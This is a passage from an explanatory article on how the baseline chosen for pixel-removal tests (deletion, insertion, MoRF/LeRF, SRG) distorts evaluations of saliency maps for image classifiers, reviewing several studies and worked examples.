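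Later work supports the concern about damage. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tests several saliency methods against random masking, using zeros and noise as replacement values. It concludes that the score falls both because information is lost and because isolated pixels make the image out-of-distribution.

A different criterion can also reverse the preference for noise. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) scored the reliability of four versions of IROF, a related removal metric, on multispectral satellite images. With MoRF, uniform noise scored 0.58, black 0.61 and the mean 0.64. With LeRF, the mean scored 0.75. The paper suggests that the mean produces fewer out-of-distribution images, and that removing the most relevant pixels first can miss changes when large parts of the image contain similar information.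 This is weak evidence for the mean, because the three MoRF scores are close and satellite images aren't ordinary photographs, but it shows that the largest gap isn't the only reasonable criterion.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion scores come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the paper that introduced the random-masking method of the same name. Deletion is a MoRF test. It sets pixels to zero from the highest-ranked down, a fixed number at a time, until none of the image is left, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better.

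Insertion instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, beginning with the top-ranked ones. If the map is good, the probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant value for deletion. They worried that adding pixels to a constant canvas would create spurious evidence. For example, the classifier might label an oval piece of the image on a plain background as a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has fewer sharp edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method. They describe the aim of deletion as being to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and found that blurring small regions didn't help because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

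That is close to the reasoning behind uniform noise, and it has the same weakness, because a replacement that fools the classifier faster may do so by adding something misleading. Petsiuk and colleagues recognise this danger for both procedures, but only their choice for insertion is designed to reduce it.

With a shared baseline, insertion would add nothing to MoRF and LeRF. As DFKI, a German research centre for AI, points out, adding the most relevant pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first. For example, restoring only the most relevant quarter of the pixels gives the same image as deleting the least relevant three quarters. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve read backward. In the worked example it would run 0.10, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90. With straight lines between the points, the area under it is 0.683, and the area under the MoRF curve is 0.375. The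 difference is about 0.31, which equals the ABPC calculated without the intact image.

This relationship does not hold for the baselines that Petsiuk and colleagues chose. Deletion ends with a blank image, and insertion starts with a blurred photograph that the classifier may still partly recognise, so subtracting one score from the other no longer cancels the damage that the replacement does equally to both.

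The experiments tested four methods on ImageNet with two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. One method, LIME, hides random segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Another, the sliding window, is a form of occlusion.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
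| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

Both scores rank the methods in the same order on both networks, which is somewhat reassuring because the scores use different baselines. But RISE has an advantage on deletion, because its random masks darken pixels to zero, just as the deletion test does. The comparison also doesn't include a random pixel ordering, so it is hard to say how much of a deletion score of 0.108 is due to the map.

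Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet-50, as one would expect of a more accurate network. This is true of insertion, but all four deletion scores are better for VGG-16, possibly because the area under the curve depends on where the curve starts. A network that is less confident about the intact photograph starts its curve lower, so it can get a lower deletion score without a better map. AOPC has the opposite bias because it measures drops from the starting score, and a higher starting score can drop further.

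*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, because a spread-out map adds useful secondary information early. It suggests this is why RISE does so well on insertion while its own method leads on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because the test images stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image (black, in its experiments). But deletion images are close to the original only in the first part of the curve, since a complete curve ends at the baseline. If the score is already near zero when the later images are tested, they add little to the area under the curve, but an early fall caused by the replacement pixels would have its full effect on the area.

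## Why does a black, white or mean-coloured patch mislead the classifier?

A person who sees a black square on a photograph assumes that it is covering something, but a standard convolutional classifier receives only pixel values and can't distinguish the square from an object in the scene. The square's colour and outline therefore affect the score just as an object's would.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether baselines favour particular classes by using images that contain only the baseline. A baseline that favoured no class would produce almost equal logits for every class. With most of the baselines they tried, the network instead confidently predicted particular classes.

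### Splitting a drop in two

The earlier split of a drop into lost information and a replacement artefact was a simplification, but we can make it exact. Let $x$ be the original photograph, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, and $K$ the set of pixels that the test has kept. Now imagine all the photographs that match $x$ on the pixels in $K$ and have something else in the hole. If we weight each one by how likely it is, the average score is the expected score given only the pixels kept:

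$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_K = x_K\big]$$

The drop is then

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \big[f(x) - v\big] + \big[v - f(\tilde{x})\big]$$

This equation holds for any $v$, since $v$ cancels out, so the brackets get their meaning from how $v$ is defined. The difference $f(x) - v$ measures how far the score falls, on average, when the contents of the hole are unknown. It doesn't include any reaction to a strange input, because all the photographs that go into $v$ are realistic. The rest, $v - f(\tilde{x})$, is the replacement's own contribution.

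In this invented example, the test has replaced the same number of pixels for each of two saliency maps of the same photograph.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the intact photograph, $f(x)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected score given the kept pixels, $v$ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score of the altered image, $f(\tilde{x})$ | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Lost information, $f(x) - v$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Replacement's contribution, $v - f(\tilde{x})$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |
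| Total drop | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Pixel-flipping would rank map A higher because replacing its top patches causes a larger drop in the classifier's score, even though it removes half as much information. This could happen if map A's top patches were scattered over a lawn, where they form a conspicuous pattern, while map B's formed a single block over the dog's head.

The replacement's contribution to the drop in score can also be negative. Suppose a black patch covers part of a black coat and the score stays at 0.90, but other plausible contents, such as a brown marking or a collar, would have lowered it to 0.70 on average. The lost information accounts for a drop of 0.20, but the replacement contributes −0.20 to the drop, so the curve stays flat.

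Nobody can calculate $v$ exactly for real photographs, because that would require knowing the probability of everything that could be in the hole. But the definition has a consequence that researchers can check. If they choose the holes at random, then for any fixed class $c$, the average of $v_c$ over all photographs equals the average score of the intact photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_c] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[f_c(X) \mid X_K]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[f_c(X)]$$

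Removing pixels makes the class of each photograph less certain, but it doesn't make any class more common. One in 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set shows a crossword puzzle, so the average probability of "crossword puzzle" should stay at about 0.001 however many pixels are removed. If that average changes, the replacement pixels must have caused the change.

A small value of $f(x) - v$ doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the removed pixels. If one of the dog's eyes is removed, almost every plausible replacement contains an eye, so $v$ stays close to $f(x)$ even if the classifier relies heavily on the eye.

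### The baseline is a colour

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that with a black reference image, integrated gradients misses the black parts of a killer whale, just as it misses the dog's black coat. They compare this to a medical model that uses blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, even though zero might look like a natural way to represent a missing measurement. If a patient had that level, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no importance.

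A removal test that uses black pixels is also insensitive to black regions, so it can miss the map's mistake. Suppose the map gives the whale's black skin a score near zero. A least-relevant-first test replaces the skin early, but the new pixels are also black, so the classifier's score doesn't change. The map's low score for the skin then appears correct.

Other colours have the same problem, as in Bach and colleagues' example of a grey box on a grey road. Giving each pixel the value farthest from its own would avoid it, much like the flip Bach and colleagues used on digits. Sturmfels and colleagues considered using such an image as a reference for integrated gradients, but they point out that it still contains a lot of information about the original. It's a crude photographic negative, in which people can often recognise the subject.

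A pixel set to zero can be either black or the mean colour, depending on whether the test sets it before or after the input is normalised. ImageNet classifiers usually normalise their input by subtracting the average of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual averages are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. If the test sets a pixel to zero before this step, the pixel is black and the network receives roughly −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8. If it does so afterwards, the network receives three zeros, which represent the mean colour, a slightly warm grey. A "zero baseline" may therefore mean black in one paper and the mean colour in another.

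Jain and colleagues attribute the popularity of black to an implicit assumption that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. In a linear model, an input of zero adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight. On a normalised scale, zero is grey rather than black, so this argument favours grey, but only weakly, because a deep network isn't linear. Jain and colleagues add that the choice is still quite arbitrary if the test masks only part of the image or the model has bias terms.

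### Borders and shapes

The edges of a patch can also mislead the classifier. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out in *EvalAttAI* that replaced pixels create a sharp contrast that the model never learned to process. Their deletion tests replace pixels with the mean of each colour channel, so the problem isn't limited to black patches.

A simple edge detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. It returns zero inside a patch of uniform colour, but at the border the result depends on the adjacent pixels in the photograph. Suppose a dog's dark fur has a value of −1.8 in normalised units and its white fur a value of 2.2. A black patch at −2.1 differs from the dark fur by only 0.3 and from the white fur by 4.3. A mean-coloured patch at 0 differs from the dark fur by 1.8 and from the white fur by 2.2. The mean colour avoids the most extreme edges but creates a stronger edge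 than black does on a dark object.

Several patches together can form a shape that resembles one of the classes. Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from a photograph of a flatworm. When they blacked out the patches, the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified the image as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they had removed. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they dropped the tokens for the missing patches instead of painting over them, and the model classified the image as a flatworm or a sea slug.

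They call this distortion missingness bias, and they measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They removed each photograph's 196 patches in random order, most salient first, and least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the patches by the saliency map of a standard ResNet-50. They had trained both networks with only basic data augmentation, namely random crops and horizontal flips, so the training included no images with missing patches.

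When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of the patches at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's remained spread roughly evenly over the classes. The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. Jain and colleagues then used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, to check how closely each new prediction was related to the old one. Once they had masked 25% of the image, the ResNet's predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph, while the transformer usually switched to a related class.

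The shift towards a few classes is the best evidence for a replacement artefact, because losing information should leave the average probability of each class unchanged. The argument isn't exact here, since Jain and colleagues counted top predictions instead of averaging probabilities, and a very uncertain classifier can rank a class first with a low probability. Still, if the average of $v$ for "crossword puzzle" is 0.001, then $v$ can reach 0.1 on at most 1% of photographs, so lost information can't explain why a network would often give that class a high probability.

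The comparison between the two networks is harder to interpret because it changes the architecture as well as the replacement. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. It still had much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further, so the architecture accounts for a good part of the difference. A cleaner comparison is with a ResNet-50 they trained on images with half of the patches blacked out. It kept its predictions much more often than the original ResNet with just as much of the photograph missing.

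Blacking out one object can also change which other objects a classifier finds. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet and a transformer to list the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs, except where they overlapped the box around another object. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's list of the other objects more than dropping the tokens changed the transformer's. Some change is reasonable, because a person standing on a wave is evidence for a surfboard, but the same people were removed for both networks.

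### Does the colour or the outline matter more?

Jain and colleagues tried three other baselines with the ResNet: the average colour of the dataset, one random colour for each image, and a random colour for each pixel. The results closely matched those for black. This suggests that colour mattered less in their experiment than the mismatch between the patch and its surroundings. Samek and colleagues' 2015 curves fell less steeply with mean colour than with noise, but given Jain and colleagues' results, we can't conclude from this that mean colour is neutral.

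Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. We'd expect this if the borders cause some of the bias, because a blurred patch has softer borders and roughly the right colours. But blurring also removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it.

The ResNet was biased at all patch sizes tested, from 14 × 14 to 56 × 56 pixels, but less so with very large patches. One possible reason is that larger patches have much less border for the same area. If we black out half of a 224 × 224 image at random, the borders between black and photograph have a total length of about 2,900 pixels with 16 × 16 patches, but only about 700 with 56 × 56 patches. However, large patches also leave larger pieces of the photograph intact, and those are easier to recognise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of borders.

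The ResNet was still significantly biased when Jain and colleagues removed superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels whose outlines tend to follow edges already in the photograph. A regular grid may explain why "crossword puzzle" was such a common mistake, but it isn't necessary for the bias.

### Scattered pixels

Some tests replace single pixels instead of patches, which creates far more border. Suppose a test replaces 9,000 pixels, or 18%, of a 224 × 224 image. Their border is about 380 pixels long if they form a solid square, but totals about 29,000 pixels if they are scattered at random.

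The early layers of a convolutional network are especially vulnerable to this. VGG-16 uses filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels. Such a filter would touch the solid square at about 19% of its positions, but at least one of the scattered pixels at about 83%. The scattered pixels act as high-frequency noise (abrupt changes from one pixel to the next), which affects most of what the first layer computes.

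However, removing scattered pixels probably destroys less information. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a pixel's neighbours reveal a lot about its original value, which makes removing pixels one by one rather meaningless. In the identity, $v$ stays close to $f(x)$, so most of the drop must come from the replacement.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* demonstrates the effect on ImageNet's validation set. It compares random ordering with six saliency methods and tracks the true class's score before softmax. Random ordering lowered the score quickly at first, faster than Grad-CAM did, but the effect faded as the test replaced more of the image. The gradient map, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did best, and their top-ranked pixels are isolated, much like random ones. Grad-CAM and the other two methods, which select adjacent pixels, did worse.

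Guided backpropagation's success is suspicious. Randomising the network's weights barely changes the maps this method produces, so they can't depend much on what the network has learned. A test that rates it above Grad-CAM may be rewarding the speckle in its maps.

To separate the effect of the pixels' position from the effect of their isolation, the paper combines Grad-CAM's ordering with a random one. It takes the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest and removes them in random order. With $N$ = 15,000, for example, the first 7,500 removals would include on average only half of Grad-CAM's top 7,500. If isolation itself did not lower the score and Grad-CAM's ranking were any good, this mixed order should lower the score more slowly than Grad-CAM's strict order.

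In the paper's tests on sets of 15,000 to 30,000 pixels, the mixed orders lowered the score faster than both strict Grad-CAM and fully random removal. Their lead over strict Grad-CAM was largest about halfway through each set and disappeared at the end, when both orders had replaced the same pixels. The mixed orders probably did better because they remove pixels from a relevant area and also leave those pixels isolated.

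This isn't quite proof, because the mixed orders also spread the damage over a wider area, and the ranking within Grad-CAM's coarse blobs might be poor. The paper acknowledges that changing the area, the isolation or the number of pixels always changes at least one of the other two.

The result is a problem for random ordering as a control. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that if erasing pixels only removed information, random removal would be the worst strategy in expectation. This is slightly too strong, since a map that ranks the pixels backwards would do worse. In practice, the textbook says, the pattern of random holes may add information that confuses the model. A map with large blobs can therefore score worse than random ordering in a single-pixel test and still be more faithful. The comparison is fairer when both orders remove patches of the same size, although randomly chosen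 patches still tend to lie farther apart than those chosen using a map.

### What changes as the test goes on

These effects generally get worse as the test replaces more of the image. Picard and colleagues' measurements along the curves also show the images moving away from the training data. Sridhar and colleagues report that the severity of missingness bias correlates strongly with the share of the input removed. In their brain scans, the predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

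They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after masking. Let $p_c$ be the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked images. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

For example, if a classifier labels half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, then $D = 0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If the shares don't change, $D$ is zero. The measure doesn't need $v$, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If masking switched the labels of ten tumour scans to "healthy" and ten healthy scans to "tumour", $D$ would stay at zero.

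Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by applying a linear correction to the logits of the masked images. Fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the image removed worked better than using a single correction for all of them, which suggests that both the type and the size of the distortion change as more of the image is removed.

As a test replaces more pixels, the amount of baseline colour keeps increasing, but the number of artificial borders rises and then falls. If the test replaces single pixels at random and the share replaced is $p$, the chance that a border separates two neighbouring pixels is $2p(1-p)$. This is 18% when a tenth of the image has been replaced, peaks at 50% when half has, and falls to zero when the whole image is a single colour. The end of a curve is therefore free of artificial borders but still not neutral, as the confident predictions for pure baseline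 images show.

The effects of the patches also don't simply add together. One black square on a photograph may have no effect, but the fortieth may complete a pattern that resembles a crossword and lower the classifier's score. On the curve, that drop would count toward the fortieth region, although it depends on the other 39 as well.

### When every map looks the same

Replacement artefacts can be large enough to hide the differences between maps. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME by removing the top-ranked patches and counting how many images kept their original prediction. For each network, they compared four rankings: its own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of the other architecture, and a random ranking.

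All four rankings changed the ResNet-50's predictions at roughly the same rate when patches were replaced with black. When tokens were dropped from the ViT-S instead, the network's own map did best and its twin's map came second. The ResNet's map and the random ranking changed few predictions, as they should, because neither has much to do with how the transformer works.

Jain and colleagues conclude that on the ResNet, the bias from the black patches mattered more than the importance of the regions under them. But the maps may also have been bad. LIME makes its maps by hiding parts of the image, so it is exposed to the same bias as the test. When Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the ResNet with eight baseline colours, the top-ranked patches overlapped only slightly more than random selections would. If the ResNet's maps were close to random, the test was correct in not distinguishing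 them from random.

The main experiment used three removal orders, none of which came from LIME. All three changed the ResNet's predictions rapidly, but to varying extents, so the black patches hadn't completely hidden the effect of the ranking.

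## How much does the choice of baseline change which method wins?

A removal test can rank saliency methods differently under different baselines, even with the same classifier, photographs and maps. One reason is that the altered images are out-of-distribution. Another is that the test measures how the score changes when pixels are set to the baseline, and turning pixels black is a different change from turning them grey. This second effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where a given change to a pixel changes the score by the same amount in any image.

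### Three pixels and a linear model

An invented classifier computes the score $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ for an image with pixel values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The intact image scores 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.4. Each pixel's weight is fixed, whatever the other pixels' values, so replacement pixels can't form a pattern that resembles a crossword puzzle or triggers an edge detector.

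Turning pixel 2 black lowers the score by 1.2, pixel 1 by 0.9 and pixel 3 by 0.3. The order 2-1-3 therefore lowers the score fastest, from 2.4 to 1.2, 0.3 and then 0. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, pixel 1 lowers the score by 0.4 and pixel 2 by 0.2. Pixel 3 raises it by 1.2, because grey is brighter than the pixel's original value, so the best order becomes 1-2-3.

| Order of removal | Maps that give this order | Mean score, black baseline | Mean score, grey baseline |
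|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-3 | Gradient times input; integrated gradients from black | 0.975 | 2.35 |
| 1-2-3 | Integrated gradients from mid-grey | 1.05 | 2.30 |
| 3-2-1 | Gradient | 1.35 | 3.10 |

In a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the model's score by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. The best order ranks the pixels by this drop, which equals their integrated gradients attribution with $b$ as the reference image. So the test favours whichever map shares its baseline. Flipping favoured LRP on the MNIST digits for much the same reason.

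Using both removal orders doesn't stop the baseline from changing the winner here. With black, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves (ABPC) is 0.45 for the order 2-1-3 and 0.30 for 1-2-3, so 2-1-3 wins. With grey, it is 0.70 for 2-1-3 and 0.80 for 1-2-3, so 1-2-3 wins.

Both results can be correct, since the two baselines measure different things. For a linear model, the correct baseline for measuring lost information as defined earlier, $f(x) - v$, is the average value of each missing pixel given the pixels that remain. Any other value adds an error, even though the model doesn't respond unusually to it. The replacement's contribution to a drop, $v - f(\tilde{x})$, can therefore arise because the baseline differs from the likely values of the missing pixels, because the network responds badly to an unusual image, or both.

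These two confounds need separate remedies. A patch of dark fur and a patch of white fur could both look natural on a dog, but a test could rank two saliency maps differently depending on which patch it used as the replacement.

### Two propositions, one with the wrong sign

Picard and colleagues also use linear models to argue that the problem is fundamental. They prove that when the deletion test uses a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score. This holds as long as integrated gradients and occlusion also use a zero baseline, because all four methods then rank the pixels by $w_i x_i$.

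In their second proposition, they "remove" a pixel by adding noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and they conclude that the gradient map and SmoothGrad now minimise the deletion score.

The sign is wrong because the noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel changes the expected score by $+w_i/2$. Altering the pixels with the largest weights raises the score the most, so altering them first gives the *highest* deletion score. In the three-pixel example, the gradient map's order has an expected mean score of 4.15, while the reverse order has 3.65. The error seems to come from the proof for the zero baseline, which drops a minus sign halfway through but still reaches the right order. The proof for noise follows the same steps, but its terms really are positive.

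The gradient map would be optimal if the noise darkened pixels on average. If the noise were centred on zero, every order of flipping pixels would have the same expected score.

The noise in their experiments replaces the pixel instead of being added to it. For a linear model, replacing a pixel with uniform noise has the same expected effect as replacing it with mid-grey, so the best order in the example is 1-2-3. Switching between black and grey is enough to change the winner, so their broader conclusion holds, but they haven't shown that uniform noise favours gradient maps.

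### Eleven baselines on a real network

The main evidence from Picard and colleagues is experimental. They tested over 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 2,000 validation images for the deletion rankings. Their eleven baselines fall into four groups:

- noise, drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution
- a single colour, such as zero, the mean, the median or a random colour
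- local replacements, such as the image's own average colour or its pixels shuffled within a small area
- spectral replacements, which break the image into waves of different frequencies and scramble either their strengths or their positions

The deletion ranking changed considerably from one baseline to another. The same instability appeared in a vision transformer, in a test with nine baselines and 6,000 maps.

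Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet, across all eleven baselines and 14,000 maps. On the transformer they depended more on the baseline. Picard and colleagues don't take the steadiness as a reason to trust insertion, because about 80% of the insertion score came from altered images that were far from the training data. About 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close. At each step, they measured the distance between the network's internal features for the altered image and those of the nearest training image.

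Insertion may reward maps that make the image familiar to the network in as few steps as possible, whatever the baseline. If so, the ranking of methods stays steady because the same bias is present with every baseline. A map whose top pixels form one large block, for example, might do well under every baseline because the block soon becomes a recognisable piece of a photograph.

The figure for deletion is a share of the total score, but only differences between methods affect the ranking. In the earlier example with four regions, 45% of the area under the MoRF curve comes from the intact image, which is the same for every map. Most of a deletion score could therefore come from familiar images even if the differences between methods came mostly from unfamiliar ones.

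### Choosing the winner on purpose

If the baseline can change the ranking, someone can look for a baseline that favours the method they want to win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an attack on the evaluation and measure how well it works. They compare LRP, the gradient map and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which score each feature by its average effect on the output over all combinations of the other features being present or removed.

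Their simplest example uses MNIST digits and changes only the replacement. The scores are areas under the MoRF curve, so lower is better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. A researcher could defend either replacement by citing earlier papers that used it.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 common settings for ones that favoured a chosen method. The settings combined three replacements (normal noise, uniform noise and blur) with three numbers of pixels per step, with or without normalising the map. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On MNIST, KernelSHAP still scored worse than the gradient map, even in the setting chosen to help it. The searches changed several things at once, so they don't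 show how much of the effect is due to the baseline alone.

On ImageNet, where the researchers tested a ResNet-18 on 100 images, the gradient map came first in the original setting and in all three manipulated ones. They conclude that there is less room for manipulation on this dataset, but their average ranks suggest otherwise. They rank the best method in each setting 0, the next 1 and the worst 2, then divide these ranks by three. The gradient map averages 0.41 on ImageNet, the worst of the three methods, so it can have come first in at most about 39% of the settings, and another method won in the rest.

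Wickstrøm and colleagues propose reporting these averages, which they call the Mean Resilience Rank, instead of the result from a single setting. Over the four datasets, LRP averages 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient map 0.41. Averaging makes it harder to pick a setting that favors a particular method, but researchers still have to choose which settings to include. If four of five baselines were kinds of noise, the average would mostly measure performance under noise. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier.

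### Five replacements in forty set-ups

A more optimistic view comes from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They argue that the conflicting rankings follow a pattern, and that a different score removes most of the conflict. They start with an example in which the winner depends on both the replacement and the order of removal:

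| | Photograph from training set, MoRF | Photograph from training set, LeRF | Diffusion model, MoRF | Diffusion model, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| Second | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| Third | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient |

In the first two columns, the corresponding parts of a random training photograph replace the missing regions. In the other two, a generative model fills them with content that fits the rest of the image. Integrated gradients ranks either first or last, depending on the column. Earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, had observed that the two orders can disagree.

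A linear model can't produce this kind of disagreement. For any one baseline, the average MoRF and LeRF scores add up to the same total for every map. In the three-pixel example, the total is 2.4 with black and 5.4 with grey. A map that does better on one order therefore does better on the other by the same amount. When the two orders disagree on a real network, it must be because the effect of removing a region depends on which other regions have been removed.

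Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups, each on 100 ImageNet images. The set-ups used only five replacements, each combined with four region sizes and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The replacements were the dataset's mean colour, a random training photograph, a single colour taken from the image itself, a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and the diffusion model.

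Across the 40 set-ups, MoRF produced 17 different rankings of six saliency methods and a random ordering, and LeRF produced 23. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a method can be more faithful to one network than to another. Counting distinct rankings also gives a swap between two nearly tied methods the same weight as a complete reversal.

### Measuring how harsh a replacement is

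To find a pattern in these rankings, Blücher and colleagues sorted the set-ups by what they call the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". It is the average probability of the originally predicted class as regions disappear in random order:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f(x^{(s)}_{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order of the $n$ regions and $x^{(s)}_{\pi}$ is the image after $s$ of them have been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of the random control. The choice of replacement affected this score more than any other factor tested, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

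Blücher and colleagues take a high R-OMS score as a sign that the altered images are reliable, but it could also mean that the replacement removes too little. For example, a replacement that left the photograph unchanged would get an excellent score. The measure depends only on the classifier's output for the altered image, so it can't distinguish the effect of lost information from that of a replacement artefact.

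R-OMS is more useful as a measure of how far a good map can beat random ordering in a given test. Suppose the average probability under random removal is 0.2. A MoRF curve can't fall below zero, so even a perfect map can beat random ordering by at most 0.2. In a LeRF test, it can win by up to 0.8. If random removal barely affects the score, MoRF allows the larger gap and LeRF the smaller one. The gaps between the methods' curves followed this pattern in the experiments, where their size correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF.

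MoRF rankings agreed best with each other when the replacement was gentle, while LeRF rankings agreed best when it was harsh or moderate. With the harshest replacements, random ordering beat established saliency methods in both tests.

This may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Picard and colleagues found LeRF more stable than MoRF on a ResNet, whereas Blücher and colleagues found more distinct rankings with LeRF than with MoRF. Picard and colleagues called their LeRF test insertion, but the two are equivalent because they used the same baselines for insertion and deletion. Their baselines were mostly noise, flat colours and scrambled pixels, while Blücher and colleagues included two kinds of inpainting. If most of Picard and colleagues' baselines were harsh, LeRF could separate the methods more clearly, so its rankings should have been more stable. Neither study tests this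 explanation directly.

### Does combining the two orders solve the problem?

The remedy that Blücher and colleagues propose is to add a map's advantage over random ordering in the two tests:

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - \text{MoRF}) + (\text{LeRF} - \text{R-OMS}) = \text{LeRF} - \text{MoRF}$$

MoRF and LeRF are the areas under the two curves, and SRG is the symmetric relevance gain. The random control cancels out, leaving the ABPC with a slightly different divisor. Blücher and colleagues note that Samek and colleagues had described a similar measure in an appendix, and that later work hadn't adopted it.

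With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. The variance of LRP's score over the 40 set-ups was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the advantage in MoRF and 0.0128 for the advantage in LeRF. Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG separates the evaluation from the choice of replacement.

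*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* compares over 300 versions of perturbation-based methods, using nearly a billion classifier runs, and scores them all by SRG with a single baseline. It justifies using SRG partly by citing the finding that SRG is more consistent than MoRF or LeRF when the baseline changes.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with different baselines and came to the opposite conclusion. They calculated SRG for 12 methods and 10 baselines on a ResNet-50 and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They argue that the results differ because Blücher and colleagues hadn't included any baselines that remove a lot of information.

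That explanation depends on what counts as removing information. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, pasting in parts of another photograph made the original class's probability fall steeply, so by that standard they did include a harsh replacement. Picard and colleagues instead measure removal by how much the logits shrink overall. Parts of another photograph would probably do badly by this measure because they contain plenty of evidence for other classes.

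Comparing more methods also creates more chances for the order to change. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, while six methods and a random ordering form 21, so we should expect more swaps among the twelve even if every pair were equally likely to swap. Picard and colleagues present their result as ranks, which don't show whether the methods that swapped were far apart or nearly tied.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that SRG could make the baseline irrelevant. SRG cancels damage that is the same everywhere, which probably accounts for much of the improvement that Blücher and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove the effect of the reference value or damage that depends on position. The three-pixel example has no out-of-distribution problem, yet the method that wins under SRG still depends on whether the baseline is black or grey.

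Even if all five replacements produced the same ranking, that ranking could still be wrong. Blücher and colleagues measured consistency by comparing each ranking with the most frequent one, which they treated as the ground truth. If every replacement gave smooth maps better scores than speckled ones, the rankings would agree for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

### The advantage of a matching baseline

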